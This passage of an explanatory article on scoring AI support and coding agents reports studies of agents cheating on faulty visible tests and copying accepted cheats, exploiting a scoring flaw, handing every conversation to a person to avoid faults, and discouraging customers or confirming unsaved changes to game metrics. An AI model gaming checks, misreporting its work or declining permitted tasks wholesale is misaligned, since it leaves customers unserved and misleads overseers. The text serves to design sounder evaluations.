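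Even without a planted cheat, 33% of agents cheated in the first round in teams that started with an empty record. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 in a team without it.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents warned that the test was faulty, cheating reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. Timing mattered in the smaller teams, where 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so when the cheat was already recorded as accepted.

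These rates don't apply to every agent or every job. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Most of the agents ran on a single model, and all the tasks were programming problems that nobody could pass honestly, which put unusually strong pressure on them to cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the habit didn't always carry over.

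Import AI (2026) summarises a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the scoring system without any prompting, and the exploit spread through a shared library of successful submissions. Other agents objected to it, also unprompted.

Vaid's results are a reason for caution wherever agents close or check one another's work. Suppose the web shop's agents look up solved tickets to see how colleagues handled similar problems. If one agent closes a missing-parcel complaint by telling the customer to open a new ticket, the others will find that reply labeled "Solved" and may copy it. Reopening the ticket later may not stop them, just as most agents still copied the cheat despite the audit note.

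The shop could keep a ticket out of the shared examples until its observation window has passed. Vaid similarly recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. His experiments didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops the spread, but he suggests studying it. Copying also makes agents' failures less independent, so treating every closure in an audit sample as a separate event will understate the uncertainty.

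### Scoring the tasks an agent avoids

Both of Composer's loopholes relied on outcomes that carried no penalty. A flat penalty for avoidance, the obvious fix, can make other failures worse. In the scoring model above, with a 2-point rework penalty and 80% of unhappy customers returning, the agent declines tickets when its chance of success is below 37.5%. Adding a 0.3-point penalty for declining lowers that threshold to about 19%, so the agent closes many tickets it should have passed to a person.

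A better scoring method accounts for whether the agent had good reason to decline. T-Tech's agent earns credit for handing over a conversation if the customer asked for a person, or if the case required neither a knowledge-base search nor the customer's records. Even then, it earns less if another of its eight attempts produced a better-scoring written answer.

T-Tech also found that penalizing unsupported claims can encourage evasion. Stoianov and colleagues compared a reward for factual accuracy alone with one that also counted how much useful information the answer covered. When the agent was rewarded for accuracy alone, a language-model judge flagged errors in fewer of its answers (24.8% against 32.5%), but the agent addressed the customer's need less often (61.8% against 68.3%).

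The final agent gave a written answer in 88.9% of test cases, up from 72.3% before training, but it addressed the customer's need in only 71.5%, down from 89.0%. A count of avoided tasks wouldn't have shown that drop. The agent also became much more accurate, though, so the training was probably still worthwhile.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) report a starker example from the food-delivery service Keeta in *CARE*. They trained one version of Keeta's support agent to prefer corrected decisions over its own past mistakes, and the agent began handing every conversation to a person in the first turn. Reviewers found faults in 1.88% of this version's conversations, slightly fewer than the 1.97% for the version Keeta deployed. But it passed only 15.1% of 559 simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for the deployed version.

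Jiang and colleagues blame the training method and the small number of examples for the agent handing everything over, so it probably didn't learn to exploit the fault rate. The fault rate would still have ranked it above the better agent. Keeta avoided that mistake by averaging the share of cases passed with the share of conversations free of faults. The agent that handed everything over scored 56.6, and the better one scored 96.1.

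A company can test refusals by sending a random sample of declined tasks to a second agent, or back to the first with an instruction to try them. A person should check the results before they reach a customer. If half of the attempts succeed, the agent is declining too much.

### Keeping one indicator out of training

If training rewards one measure of success, an independent measure can show whether the improvement is real. The web shop might train its agent to reduce the number of customers who come back through chat within seven days, then check the result against phone calls within 30 days, which it keeps out of the reward.

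T-Tech similarly left repeat contacts out of its reward and monitored them separately. In an eight-day randomised test with about 17,500 conversations per group, the share of conversations closed without a person rose from 63.3% with the old scripted bot to 80.8% with the new agent. Repeat contacts within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. This fall is more convincing because the new agent wasn't trained to produce it, but it also had better documentation and tools, which may explain part of the difference. The 48-hour window would also miss a customer who returns the following week because a bonus hasn't arrived.

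After the first update to Keeta's new agent, its fault rate in simulated cases fell from 6.42% to 4.35%, but customer satisfaction, which was not used in training, went from 4.6 points below the existing agent's to 8.0 points below. Few customers left ratings, so the wider gap may be due to chance. After five updates, satisfaction was about the same for both agents.

Similarly, in *SpecBench* (2026), strong and weak models alike scored near the maximum on coding tests they could see, and only hidden tests separated them. Hidden tests can miss shortcuts too. *EvilGenie* (2025) found three cases in which a coding agent passed both the visible and the hidden tests with a solution that wouldn't work in general.

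An indicator also loses its independence if the company repeatedly uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, with a true return rate of 10%, and the company measures each on 1,000 conversations. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 8.2% on average, by chance alone. The company should measure the chosen version again on new conversations before it reports an improvement.

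An agent that discourages customers until they give up will improve both the rework indicator used in training and the one kept outside it, because neither counts those customers. The company then needs evidence that doesn't depend on customers coming back.

### Checking records the agent can't edit

Keeta's simulation evaluates agents by what happened in the order system. A refund counts only if the system carried it out, whatever the agent says. This would catch an agent that confirms a change of address it never saved, even if no customer complained.

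Not every outcome has a record that a program can check, so a company may need people to audit a random share $a$ of closed tickets. Suppose it ignores returns in the score and deducts $k/a$ points for each failure an audit finds. The expected score becomes

$$1 - \frac{k}{a} \times a(1-p) = 1 - k(1-p)$$

The score no longer depends on the return probability $r$, so the agent gains nothing by discouraging customers from returning. With $k = 2$ and $p = 0.1$, closing a ticket now scores −0.8 on average instead of 0.64, so the agent does better by declining.

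The drawback is that the score is noisy. If auditors check 2% of tickets, the agent loses 100 points for each failure they find and none for any other. Even averaged over 1,000 tickets, the score would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. Training on it would take a lot of data, so a small company would do better to use the audit to decide whether to release a new version.

If the audit checks only whether the address field changed, an agent can pass by updating the order after the parcel has left. The courier's delivery scan is a better test because the agent can't edit it and it shows where the parcel went.
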